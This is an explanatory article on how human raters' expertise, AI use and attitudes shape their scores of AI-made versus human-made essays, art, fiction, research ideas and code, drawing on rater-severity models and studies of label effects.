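# How raters' backgrounds and experience with AI tools affect their ratings of AI-produced work

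## How a rater's background can change a score

Researchers often judge the quality of AI-produced work by asking people to rate it. These raters score or compare essays, pictures, computer programs or research ideas, some made by people and some by AI systems. They may be professionals in the field, students, or members of the public who are paid a small fee to rate work through a website. Human judgement is usually the standard because qualities such as originality and clarity have no agreed mechanical measure. But raters differ in how strictly they mark, what they notice and what they think of AI, and some of these differences affect the results.

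Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly typical study of this kind, *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*. They gathered 1,000 simple drawings, 548 by people and 452 by Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Visual artists made about half of the human drawings, and people without that training made the rest. The prompts for about half of the AI drawings included an idea from a human participant. The researchers then recruited 255 raters online, who each scored 120 drawings on five 7-point scales (liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics, and curiosity and interest). The raters did not know where the drawings came from.

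Most readers of such a study remember the AI–human gap, which is the mean score of the AI-made work minus the mean score of the human-made work. The gap is negative when the AI work scores lower, as it did here.

Some researchers show raters two works side by side and ask which is better. Some tell raters who made each work, and a few deliberately give false information. The label effect is the score a work gets under an AI label minus the score it gets under a human label. For example, researchers can measure it by showing one group of raters a poem under a poet's name and telling another group that a chatbot wrote the same poem. Raters can still guess who made a work when authorship is hidden. Believed authorship is who a rater thinks made the work, whether from a label or a guess.

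### Four kinds of background

"Experience with AI" can mean several things, which are worth distinguishing. AI use is how often, and for what tasks, a rater works with AI tools. AI knowledge is what the rater understands about how AI works. Domain expertise is training or professional experience in the field the work belongs to, and attitude toward AI is the rater's general opinion of the technology. For example, an illustrator might generate images for clients every day but not know how an image model learns, and resent the technology. This rater is high on AI use and domain expertise, low on AI knowledge, and has an unfavourable attitude. A study that recorded only daily AI use could not distinguish this illustrator from a daily user who is enthusiastic about AI.

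Such people do not seem to be rare. CIO Dive reported on a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 software developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers: use of AI tools had gone up while favourable opinion had gone down, and the experienced developers were the most sceptical. The general public shows something similar by age. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that those under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them expect it to have a negative effect on society, against 37% of people aged 50 and over. (That compares age groups, so it does not show that the heaviest individual users are the gloomiest.)

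How often people use AI is also a poor guide to how much they know about it. In *A study on the current status and associated factors of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 389 undergraduate nursing students, the average AI literacy score was 55.9 for daily users, 56.5 for weekly users and 55.8 for monthly users. Only students who used AI less than monthly scored noticeably lower. Knowledge and attitude were weakly correlated (0.285) among the 1,482 students in *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, so either one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

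Background variables can also differ in what they predict. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), respondents tried to tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones. Those who called themselves art experts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for those with no familiarity with human art. Respondents who disliked AI art were no worse at the task than others.

### A simple model of a score

To see where background enters, it helps to split the score that one rater gives one work into four parts:

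score = quality of the work − severity of the rater + the rater's AI term + noise

Severity is a rater's tendency to score all work low, whether a person or AI made it. The AI term is the amount a rater adds to or subtracts from the score of AI-made work, and it is zero for human-made work. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as tiredness, mood or a misclick. If a work has quality 5, and a rater has severity 1 and an AI term of −0.5, the expected score is 3.5 if AI made the work and 4 if a person did.

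The first two parts come from educational testing, where examiners have long known that some markers are harsher than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the field's standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model, to AI-written summaries. It describes the odds that a rater gives a work one point on the scale rather than the point below:

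log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of score k, θ is the quality of the work, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how reluctant this rater is to give score k rather than the score below it. Statisticians can estimate all of these from a table of ratings if there is enough overlap in the work that raters score.

This equation has no AI term. It assumes that each rater is equally severe on every work, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises as possibly unrealistic because a rater may be harder on some subjects than on others. Testing specialists call this problem differential rater functioning. In *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, Wind (2023) defines it as severity that depends systematically on irrelevant characteristics of the student,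 after controlling for the student's achievement. In a study of AI work, whether a person or an AI made the work takes the place of a student characteristic such as gender or race.

A rater can be severe without being biased against a particular group of test-takers. Eckes found that raters of a test of German as a foreign language differed strongly in severity but, as a group, showed no gender bias.

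### When severity cancels

Suppose two raters split the scoring in a study where every work, AI or human, has a true quality of 5. One rater gives every work a 5, and the other, who is more severe, gives every work a 4. Scheduling happens to give the severe rater 80% of the AI works and 20% of the human works. The AI works then average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2, and the human works average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8. This produces an apparent AI–human gap of −0.6, even though the works are equally good. In general, the false gap is the difference in severity times the difference between the severe rater's shares of the AI and human works, here −1 × (0.8 − 0.2).

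The false gap disappears when the severe rater scores the same share of the AI works as of the human works. If that share is half, both kinds average 4.5, which is lower than the lenient rater alone would have given. Paired choices also avoid the false gap, since one rater judges both sides of every pair.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how the way work is assigned to raters affects whether a study's results can be repeated. They had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, then used those ratings to simulate many studies with different assignment rules. Without any rule, a lenient rater may by chance receive most of one system's output and raise its score. Giving every rater equal amounts from each system helped a great deal. Giving one rater all the systems' versions of the same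 document generally helped more, because it also accounts for raters who are strict only about certain kinds of text. In the English–German data, this second rule roughly doubled the chance that a repeat of the study would agree with every significant difference in the first. These raters were experienced and knew the task well, so it is less certain how much the rules would help with novices.

Raters can be balanced for a particular comparison even if each of them scores only some of the work. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four audiologists scored simulated consultations without knowing which came from the AI system. Two of the four scored each consultation, and the researchers fixed the assignments in advance so that every rater had a balanced mix of AI and human consultations. One rater scored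 only the consultations in Chinese. Because that rater's mix was balanced between AI and human consultations but not between languages, how strictly that rater scores should not affect the AI–human gap, but it would affect a comparison between Chinese and English scores.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used OpenAI data in which 15 raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and a range of models. After they adjusted the scores for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback moved above all the other models and the human-written summaries. They conclude that some sources had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

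One problem with this explanation is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they took on, so differences in severity should already have largely cancelled out. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, and the same rater's estimated severity varied from source to source. Part of what they removed may therefore have been noise, or how some raters treated particular sources, rather than raters' general severity. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept.

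### When the gap depends on the rater

Now let two other raters each score all the works, so that the design is perfectly balanced. The mean scores come out as follows.

| | AI works | Human works | AI–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rater B | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Both together | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The gap of −0.5 is specific to this pair of raters. A panel with three raters like B for every one like A would produce −0.75, and the reverse panel −0.25. Reshuffling the works would not remove this dependence on the panel's makeup, and a larger sample from the same pool would only make the figure more precise. If raters who do not use AI penalise AI work more than those who do, the share of non-users on the panel partly determines the headline gap, even in a careful study.

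Rater A scored the AI works lower than the other rater did, but showed no gap between AI and human work. Someone who had collected ratings of only the AI works would have thought A was the one biased against AI. If a study compares two groups' ratings of AI work but includes no human work, its results can't show whether the lower-scoring group marks AI work down or is severe in general.

The AI term can also reflect rating habits unrelated to AI. Some raters stay near the middle of any scale, a habit that testing specialists call centrality. If the human works really are two points better, such a rater may score the AI works only one point lower, and will seem more lenient toward AI than a colleague who uses the full range.

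Researchers have to test case by case whether a given trait changes severity, the gap, or both. In the drawing study, Rondini and colleagues had every rater first fill in a 14-item questionnaire on aesthetic responsiveness, meaning how strongly a person reacts to art and other aesthetic experiences. When they split the raters at the median, the more responsive half gave higher creativity scores overall. Both halves ranked the kinds of drawing in much the same way, with visual artists at the top, non-artists and the AI drawings based on human ideas close together below them, and the AI drawings without a human idea at the bottom. The difference in pattern between the halves was not significant (χ²(3) = 1.51, p = 0.68). In the preprint of the same study, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) mention a small exception. Only the more responsive half scored the non-artists significantly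 above the AI drawings based on human ideas.

So this trait worked almost entirely like leniency, and it could do little to bias the comparison because each rater scored a balanced mix of drawings. However, a median split is a coarse way to group raters, and a non-significant result does not rule out a modest difference. The result also does not extend to attitudes toward AI. A rater who detested AI art would have had little opportunity to mark it down, since the drawings were unlabeled and, in a separate test with some of them, people could not reliably tell the AI ones from the human ones.

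### Bias or skill

Ratings can show that two raters' gaps differ, but not which gap is right. In the table above, B may be prejudiced, or A may be missing something. If every rater took half a point off AI work out of dislike, the scores would be the same as if the work were half a point worse.

Whether a difference in scores reflects bias or skill depends on its cause. If a score changes only because raters believe someone or something else made the work, the change is bias, provided that the researchers meant to measure the work alone. If scores differ because some raters notice features of the work that others overlook, the difference may reflect skill.

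A doctor and a lay reader might both score AI-written medical advice that gives a dangerous dose. If only the doctor marks it down, the doctor's lower score is justified. But if the same doctor marks down a faultless text after learning that a chatbot wrote it, that is bias. Whether to correct for this bias depends on the purpose of the ratings. A newspaper that wants to know how readers will receive articles labelled as AI-written should not correct for the label's effect, because that is what it wants to measure.

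Noticing a feature of an essay doesn't always mean that a rater is judging its quality skillfully. A rater may spot a phrase typical of chatbots, conclude that a chatbot wrote the essay, and take off a point for that reason. One way to check for this is to show the same essay to similar raters under a credible human name. If the penalty disappears, it came from the belief about who wrote the essay. Comparing scores with raters' guesses about authorship gives weaker evidence, because a rater may guess "human" because the essay is good. Changing the stated author can also test whether a rater who admires AI scores an essay higher when it has an AI label.

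## Choosing expert or lay raters

Experts and lay people can reach opposite verdicts on the same AI work, and either skill or bias may be the reason.

### The same fiction, two groups of readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and 28 human writers imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers came from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words from a brief that described the scene and the author's style and included 20 samples of the author's prose.

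The AI excerpts came in two versions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the first from the same brief as the writers. For the second, the researchers chose 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works.

Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt of the same scene, without knowing who had written either. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In another they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The 28 MFA writers were the expert readers, but never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Three expert readers and about 20 lay readers judged each pair in each task, for a total of 10,920 judgments.

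Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours AI. These look more dramatic than the choices behind them. The researchers divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, and in a paired choice every win for one is a loss for the other. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

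An odds ratio of 4 therefore means that raters chose the AI's work two times out of three. The table gives each odds ratio, its 95% confidence interval, and the share of choices that went to AI.

| | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (0.06–0.28), 27% | 1.82 (1.53–2.15), 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (1.16–3.02), 58% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66), 70% |
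| Closeness to style, prompted AI | 0.16 (0.08–0.29), 29% | 1.06 (0.90–1.25), 51% |
| Closeness to style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (4.69–14.2), 74% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28), 80% |

With ordinary prompting, expert and general readers disagreed about whether the AI or human excerpts were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, though general readers still preferred them by a significantly wider margin.

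MFA readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the writing quality of excerpts produced by prompting, kappa was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. For excerpts produced after fine-tuning, it was 0.67 among MFA readers and 0.12 among general readers.

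Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to diverse tastes. Careless reading would also lower agreement, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write the explanation required for each choice. Carelessness can't fully explain the result, since random choices would have pulled the odds ratios toward 1, and general readers clearly preferred the AI excerpts on quality. With a kappa of 0.08, the ratings of three or four lay readers reveal very little about any single text. Establishing even the group's average preference takes many readers and many texts.

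The higher agreement among MFA readers doesn't prove that they were right, because they trained in similar programmes and may have learned the same tastes there.

### What the MFA readers were reacting to

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed a related set of judgments from the same 28 experts and 131 lay judges. They used the majority vote of three experts or five lay judges for each pair. When human writing was compared with prompted AI, experts preferred the quality of the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%, a difference of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the difference shrank to 6.7 points because the experts' preference for human writing fell by 44.9 points, while the lay judges' fell by 12.9.

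Majority votes exaggerate a group's preference. If three readers each independently choose the human excerpt 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. The individual judgments in the larger study show less extreme results, with a difference of about 30 points before fine-tuning and 12 after. The remaining difference was statistically significant in the larger study but not in the smaller analysis, so it is safer to say that fine-tuning narrowed the gap than that it closed it. The two analyses used the same experts, so they are not independent confirmations.

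The human excerpts came from the same writers throughout. If the MFA readers had been responding to some quality that only human writing can have, they should have gone on preferring it. Instead their preference reversed when the AI text changed, which suggests that they had been reacting to features of prompted AI prose that fine-tuning removes. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the fine-tuned excerpts covered fewer authors and came from only one of the three models.)

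Clichés seem to be one such feature. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more AI-like Pangram rated a text, the less often MFA readers chose it, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the rating. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that relationship, and the three style features the researchers measured together accounted for 25.4%, leaving about three quarters unexplained.

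In their written explanations, lay judges praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery, and passages that explained too much. One lay judge complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. A reader who doesn't know this may mark down an imitation for being accurate.

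The experts' lower opinion of prompted AI could reflect bias or skill. Nobody told them who had written each excerpt, so labels can't explain it. But clichés may have given the AI excerpts away, as they often do to frequent users of chatbots. Fine-tuning removes the clichés, which are both a flaw in the writing and a clue to its source, so the reversal in the experts' opinion after fine-tuning is consistent with either bias or skill. The reasons the experts gave suggest skill, although people can give good reasons for choices they made on other grounds.

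Trained readers do not always apply the standards they claim to hold. In interviews after the experiment, some of the writers were shocked to learn that they had preferred AI excerpts. One had expected to be better at telling the difference, and another admitted looking mainly for readability.

The results may also not extend to whole stories, because a writer makes few decisions about plot in a 450-word excerpt written to a detailed brief. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that narrative choices still distinguish AI fiction from human fiction after the surface style has been removed. An editor reading a complete manuscript could therefore object to narrative choices that don't appear in short excerpts.

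### Readers who weigh different features

Most earlier studies of AI fiction used only one kind of reader, and their verdicts conflict. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, asked whether differences between readers could account for this. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varies. They start from a simple model of how reader j values story x:

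U_j(x) = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j17·x_17

Here x_1 to x_17 are the story's features, and each w is the weight this reader gives to one of them. To approximate the weights, the researchers trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher, based on the differences between the stories. Unlike the formula, these models also allow for combinations of features. The researchers recorded how heavily each model relied on each feature, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the readers into two groups by these weights, without information about their backgrounds.

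One group turned out to be mainly lay readers, whose choices depended on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, rhetorical variety and changes of mood. Literature students fell into both groups. An accessible story with elaborate sentences and a uniformly cheerful mood could therefore win in a study with one kind of rater and lose in a study with the other, even if both sets of researchers worked carefully.

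Marco and colleagues' comparison of experts and non-experts is weakened because the two groups read different stories. In one dataset, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and favoured the AI text 57.6% of the time. In another, literary experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and favoured the AI text 2.2% of the time. The readers differed in expertise, but the human writing was also far stronger in the second dataset. The stories could even have helped to create the two groups, because a feature that hardly varies within a dataset can't predict much there, whoever the readers are. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their division into experts and non-experts depends on the dataset. Chakrabarty's experiment avoids this problem by giving both groups the same pairs.

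Experts and lay readers may have given features different weights because they noticed or valued different things. But the analysis is correlational, so bias could also explain the difference. If human stories have more varied moods, a reader who guesses that a story is human and rates it higher for that reason will appear to value varied moods.

### Art experts and the AI label

In one experiment, experts reacted to who they were told had made a set of paintings, even though the paintings were the same. Gu and Li (2022), in *Who made the paintings*, showed paintings by human artists to 143 people with art training and 156 without it. They told some participants that an AI system called AlphaART had generated the paintings and told the others that famous artists had made them. Participants rated how much they liked each painting from 0 to 100.

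| | "AI" | "Famous artists" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art experts | 59.8 | 70.5 | −10.7 |
| Non-experts | 67.4 | 69.3 | −1.9 |

By the test for bias or skill, the difference between the two groups is bias, at least if the aim was to measure the paintings alone. The experts were not harsher in general, since both groups gave almost the same ratings to paintings they attributed to artists. Skill at spotting flaws in AI paintings can't explain the difference either, because none of the paintings were made by AI.

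The evidence is weaker than the gap of almost nine points between the two label effects might suggest. The difference in liking only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), though the difference was clearer when Gu and Li asked whether people would want to collect the paintings (p = 0.004). The labels also differed in the artist's fame, not just in whether the artist was human or AI, so some of the experts' 10.7 points may have been a bonus for fame. A comparison with unknown artists would have shown whether this was so. The "experts" were students and teachers at a single Chinese art academy, whom Gu and Li classed as experts if they had ever had art training or worked in the field.

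Other research on expertise and the AI label is mixed. Gu and Li cite one study in which musicians were more biased than non-musicians against computer-composed music, and another in which art education made no difference to bias against computer-generated pictures. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports a small to moderate average bias, but results varied so much between studies that a general bias seems unlikely.

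Art experts don't always rate work lower when it is labelled as AI-made, but researchers can't assume that training prevents this bias. In *Beauty Is Human*, people who knew more about art were no less inclined than others to favour pictures they believed a human had made. Researchers who hire experts for their artistic judgement should therefore not tell them whether a person or an AI made the work.

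### Expert reviewers and research ideas

Even well-qualified raters who don't know whether a person or an AI produced the work may be unable to judge it well if it lacks the information they need. The clearest case comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers to write project proposals, review them, or both. The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but the study's design is still worth copying.

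The 79 reviewers had each published at least two papers, and 72 of them had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Each picked two preferred topics from a list of seven, such as factuality or coding, and Si and colleagues assigned proposals at random within those topics. Everyone reviewed at least one human and one AI proposal, and nobody reviewed work from their own institution. An AI model had rewritten all the proposals in a uniform style. In a small check, experts tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. On scales from 1 to 5, the reviewers rated both their familiarity with the topic and their confidence in their reviews at 3.7 on average.

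Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a 10-point scale. The difference held whether the researchers treated each review separately, averaged the scores for each idea, or compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea. The last test matters most for rater effects because it removes differences in how harshly reviewers score. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

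Yet the reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked how well one half's scores predicted which ideas the other half had placed in the top or bottom quarter. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers could see finished experiments.

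In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the results without knowing which ideas came from AI.

Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones once researchers had carried the ideas out. The average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ideas. The overall score fell by 1.98 for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. Chance may explain a little of this, because the AI ideas that the researchers carried out had scored somewhat better in the first round than AI ideas in general, though only by about half a point on effectiveness.

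The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when the scores were averaged by project. The follow-up does establish that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since the reviewers did not know the source in either round and the first panel had favoured AI. More likely, the reviewers had limited ability to judge from a proposal whether an idea would work. In the first round, an idea's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting it seemed (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible it seemed (0.10). A proposal can sound exciting before anyone has tried it, so experts need to see results to judge whether the idea works. Having more experts read the proposal does not solve this problem.

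### Matching the raters to the question

**Experts are the better choice when the question is professional quality.** Lay ratings can be a very poor substitute on technical criteria. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examines AI-written news summaries rated by both experts and online workers. The experts' scores distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the workers' scores varied mainly with the news article. An AI judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the workers'. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the online workers' most common score for summaries was 4 on all four criteria, whereas the experts' most common score changed with the criterion, so such workers may not be applying the criteria at all.

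Expert raters need real expertise that is close to the task. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Online workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, other online workers 69.0%, and local students with a background in the subject 80.8%. The self-described experts were not necessarily lying, because the website's description of expertise may have been unclear. Either way, a short test with known answers, or a check of publications or employment, is better than asking raters to tick a box.

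**Questions about reception call for raters from the intended audience.** *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study in which lay readers preferred AI poems to those of famous poets. About 90% of those readers rarely read poetry, and the paper argues that the result reflects immediate appeal more than literary value. This is a fair objection to a claim about literary merit, but it has less force if the question is what people who seldom read poetry enjoy. "Lay" covers many audiences, though, so a poetry magazine that wants to know how its subscribers would respond should ask them rather than rely on that study.

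**Using both expert and lay raters is best when their ratings may differ.** In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), online workers gave comforting messages higher average ratings than trained experts did on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The experts' ratings are the better guide for training counsellors, but predicting whether a message will comfort someone also requires ratings from people like those who will receive it.

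Experts and lay raters should rate the same works, and each rater should see a balanced mix of AI and human work. The two groups need not be the same size. Expert time is expensive (Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA readers $75 for ten judgments of quality), but a few experts per work can be enough if they agree fairly well, while a work of fiction may need twenty lay readers.

Expert and lay results should stay separate. For Chakrabarty's prompted excerpts, 3 MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each pair. When judging quality, the MFA readers chose the AI excerpt 27% of the time and the general readers chose it 57% of the time. Pooling their judgments would give AI (3 × 27% + 19 × 57%) / 22, or about 53% of the choices, a near tie that hides how often the trained readers rejected the AI excerpt, which was almost three times out of four.

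## Choosing between raters who use AI and raters who do not

Gu and Li's art experts liked the same paintings less when they believed AI had made them. Raters' own use of AI might change how they react to being told that work is AI-made. Someone who asks a chatbot for help every day may see nothing wrong with a colleague doing the same, while someone who has never tried one may see it as cheating. There is fairly good evidence that AI users and non-users judge people who use AI differently, but it is much less certain whether they also judge AI-made work differently.

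### Creative writing with an AI label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on AI labels, 16 preregistered studies of creative writing with 27,491 participants. In most of them, participants read a short poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that a person had, such as a poet or a participant in an earlier study. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

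The researchers tried to shrink this penalty in much of the series. They compared first-person with third-person writing, poetry with prose, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some participants to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality. Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. Nothing worked reliably, and the occasional promising result did not hold up. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger, but two follow-up experiments did not reproduce this.

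Presenting the AI as a person's assistant also did little to reduce the penalty. In one experiment with five prize-winning stories by human writers, telling participants that AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and telling them that a person had written it using AI lowered it by 0.390. The penalty therefore applies to good writing too, not only to mediocre chatbot prose.

Raj and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with ChatGPT and similar tools, and found no consistent sign that familiarity changed the penalty for work labeled as AI-generated. This is the most direct evidence on whether experience with AI affects how people react to the label, and it suggests that any effect is small or unreliable, at least for fiction and poetry. It is not conclusive, because familiarity is only a rough measure of use and the experiments ended in June 2024, when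 far fewer people had years of experience with AI.

Experience with AI may matter little here partly because readers seem to object to AI writing as inauthentic. Someone can be happy for AI to draft emails and still want poems to come from a person who has felt something. In every experiment that measured perceived authenticity, the label's effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for authenticity. This is suggestive at best, since a reader who dislikes a story for any reason may also call it inauthentic.

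AI labels also affect ratings of more practical writing. In *Me vs. the machine*, participants rated the same ChatGPT-written advice as less effective and lower in quality when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another online worker had.

However, ratings may exaggerate how much readers care whether AI wrote a text. In an experiment by Abel, 654 participants began a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. They rated the AI-labelled story lower, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. Publishers should therefore be careful about using the label's effect on ratings to predict sales.

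### Judging the work or judging its maker

When raters learn that someone used AI, they may change their opinion of the work, the person, or both. Only a changed opinion of the work counts towards the label effect. A reviewer can think a program works perfectly and still think less of the programmer for getting it from a chatbot. This may be reasonable, because a program that AI helped to write is weaker evidence of the programmer's skill.

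An experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu shows how much the two judgements can differ. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, and Çıtak (2025) gives more of the figures in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*. The researchers showed 1,026 engineers at a large technology company identical Python code, varying whether the supposed author was a man or a woman and whether the author had used AI.

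On an 11-point scale, the engineers rated the author's competence at 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9%. The effect size was d = −0.31, where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Ratings of the code hardly differed, averaging 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.265).

Retellings can easily confuse ratings of people with ratings of their work. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reported that engineers had rated the code itself 9% worse. That figure came from ratings of people, so it is not evidence of bias against AI-made work itself.

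The penalty varied a great deal with who was judging and whom they judged.

| | Change in points | d |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | −0.62 | −0.31 |
| Male author | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Female author | −0.83 | −0.42 |
| Reviewers who had not adopted AI | −0.90 | −0.46 |
| Reviewers who had adopted AI | not significant | −0.02 |
| Male non-adopters judging a female author | −1.79 | −0.89 |

Some of the overall penalty could be a fair discount for the AI's share of the work, but that can't explain why women's competence ratings fell twice as much as men's for the same code with the same label. Reviewers credited women with less of the AI-assisted code (35%, against 40% for men), though the gender difference in ratings remained after the researchers controlled for this.

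The division between adopters and non-adopters is the strongest evidence that a rater's own AI use matters. It also means that the headline figure depends on the panel. The d values for the two groups imply that about a third of the reviewers had adopted AI:

⅓ × (−0.02) + ⅔ × (−0.46) ≈ −0.31

If each group's reaction had stayed the same but half the panel had been adopters, the result would have been −0.24. With 97.8% adopters, it would have been about −0.03, too small for most studies to detect.

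### The Microsoft experiment

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 447 Microsoft software engineers, recruited in October and November 2025. Nearly all of them (97.8%) used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and 55% did so often or always.

Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, presented as the work of four different authors. Two of the authors were junior engineers and two were senior. The researchers randomly chose one author in each pair to be the AI user. The commit message, a short note that programmers attach to a change, stated whether AI had helped generate the code. The researchers also shuffled which author went with which code, so differences in the code could not bias the comparison.

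Butler and colleagues combined four ratings of the code's author, including competence and skill, into a single standardised score. AI use changed this score by −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). They also detected no effect on ratings of the code's quality, readability and security.

A penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on this scale, well outside the interval. A penalty of up to 0.13, nearly half that size, remains possible. The estimate is close to the −0.03 expected from the earlier results for such a panel, but the interval is wide enough to fit many other predictions.

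Other information about the authors did affect the ratings. Engineers rated the same code lower when its author was labeled junior, and rated the author as less competent (a difference of 0.178). A label could therefore sway their ratings, which makes the absence of an AI penalty more interesting. But AI use was easier to miss, because it appeared only in one sentence of the commit message, whereas the author's job title appeared next to a name and picture in a header that stayed on the screen.

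The engineers may also have held back criticism of AI because Microsoft sells AI coding tools and several of the researchers worked there. Every participant saw some authors who had used AI and some who had not, so an engineer who noticed the contrast could have guessed what the researchers were testing and avoided appearing prejudiced. Gai and colleagues compared separate groups of reviewers, which makes the purpose harder to guess.

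Only 2.2% of the Microsoft engineers, about ten people, never used AI to generate code. This is too few to compare users with non-users, so the experiment can't show that AI use caused the lack of a penalty.

### Labels that raters do not notice

A rater who overlooks a label cannot react to it. If nobody in a study reads the label, the measured effect will be zero however prejudiced the raters are. More generally,

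measured effect = share of raters who notice × average effect among those who notice

With a true penalty of −0.28 and half of the raters noticing, the study would measure −0.14.

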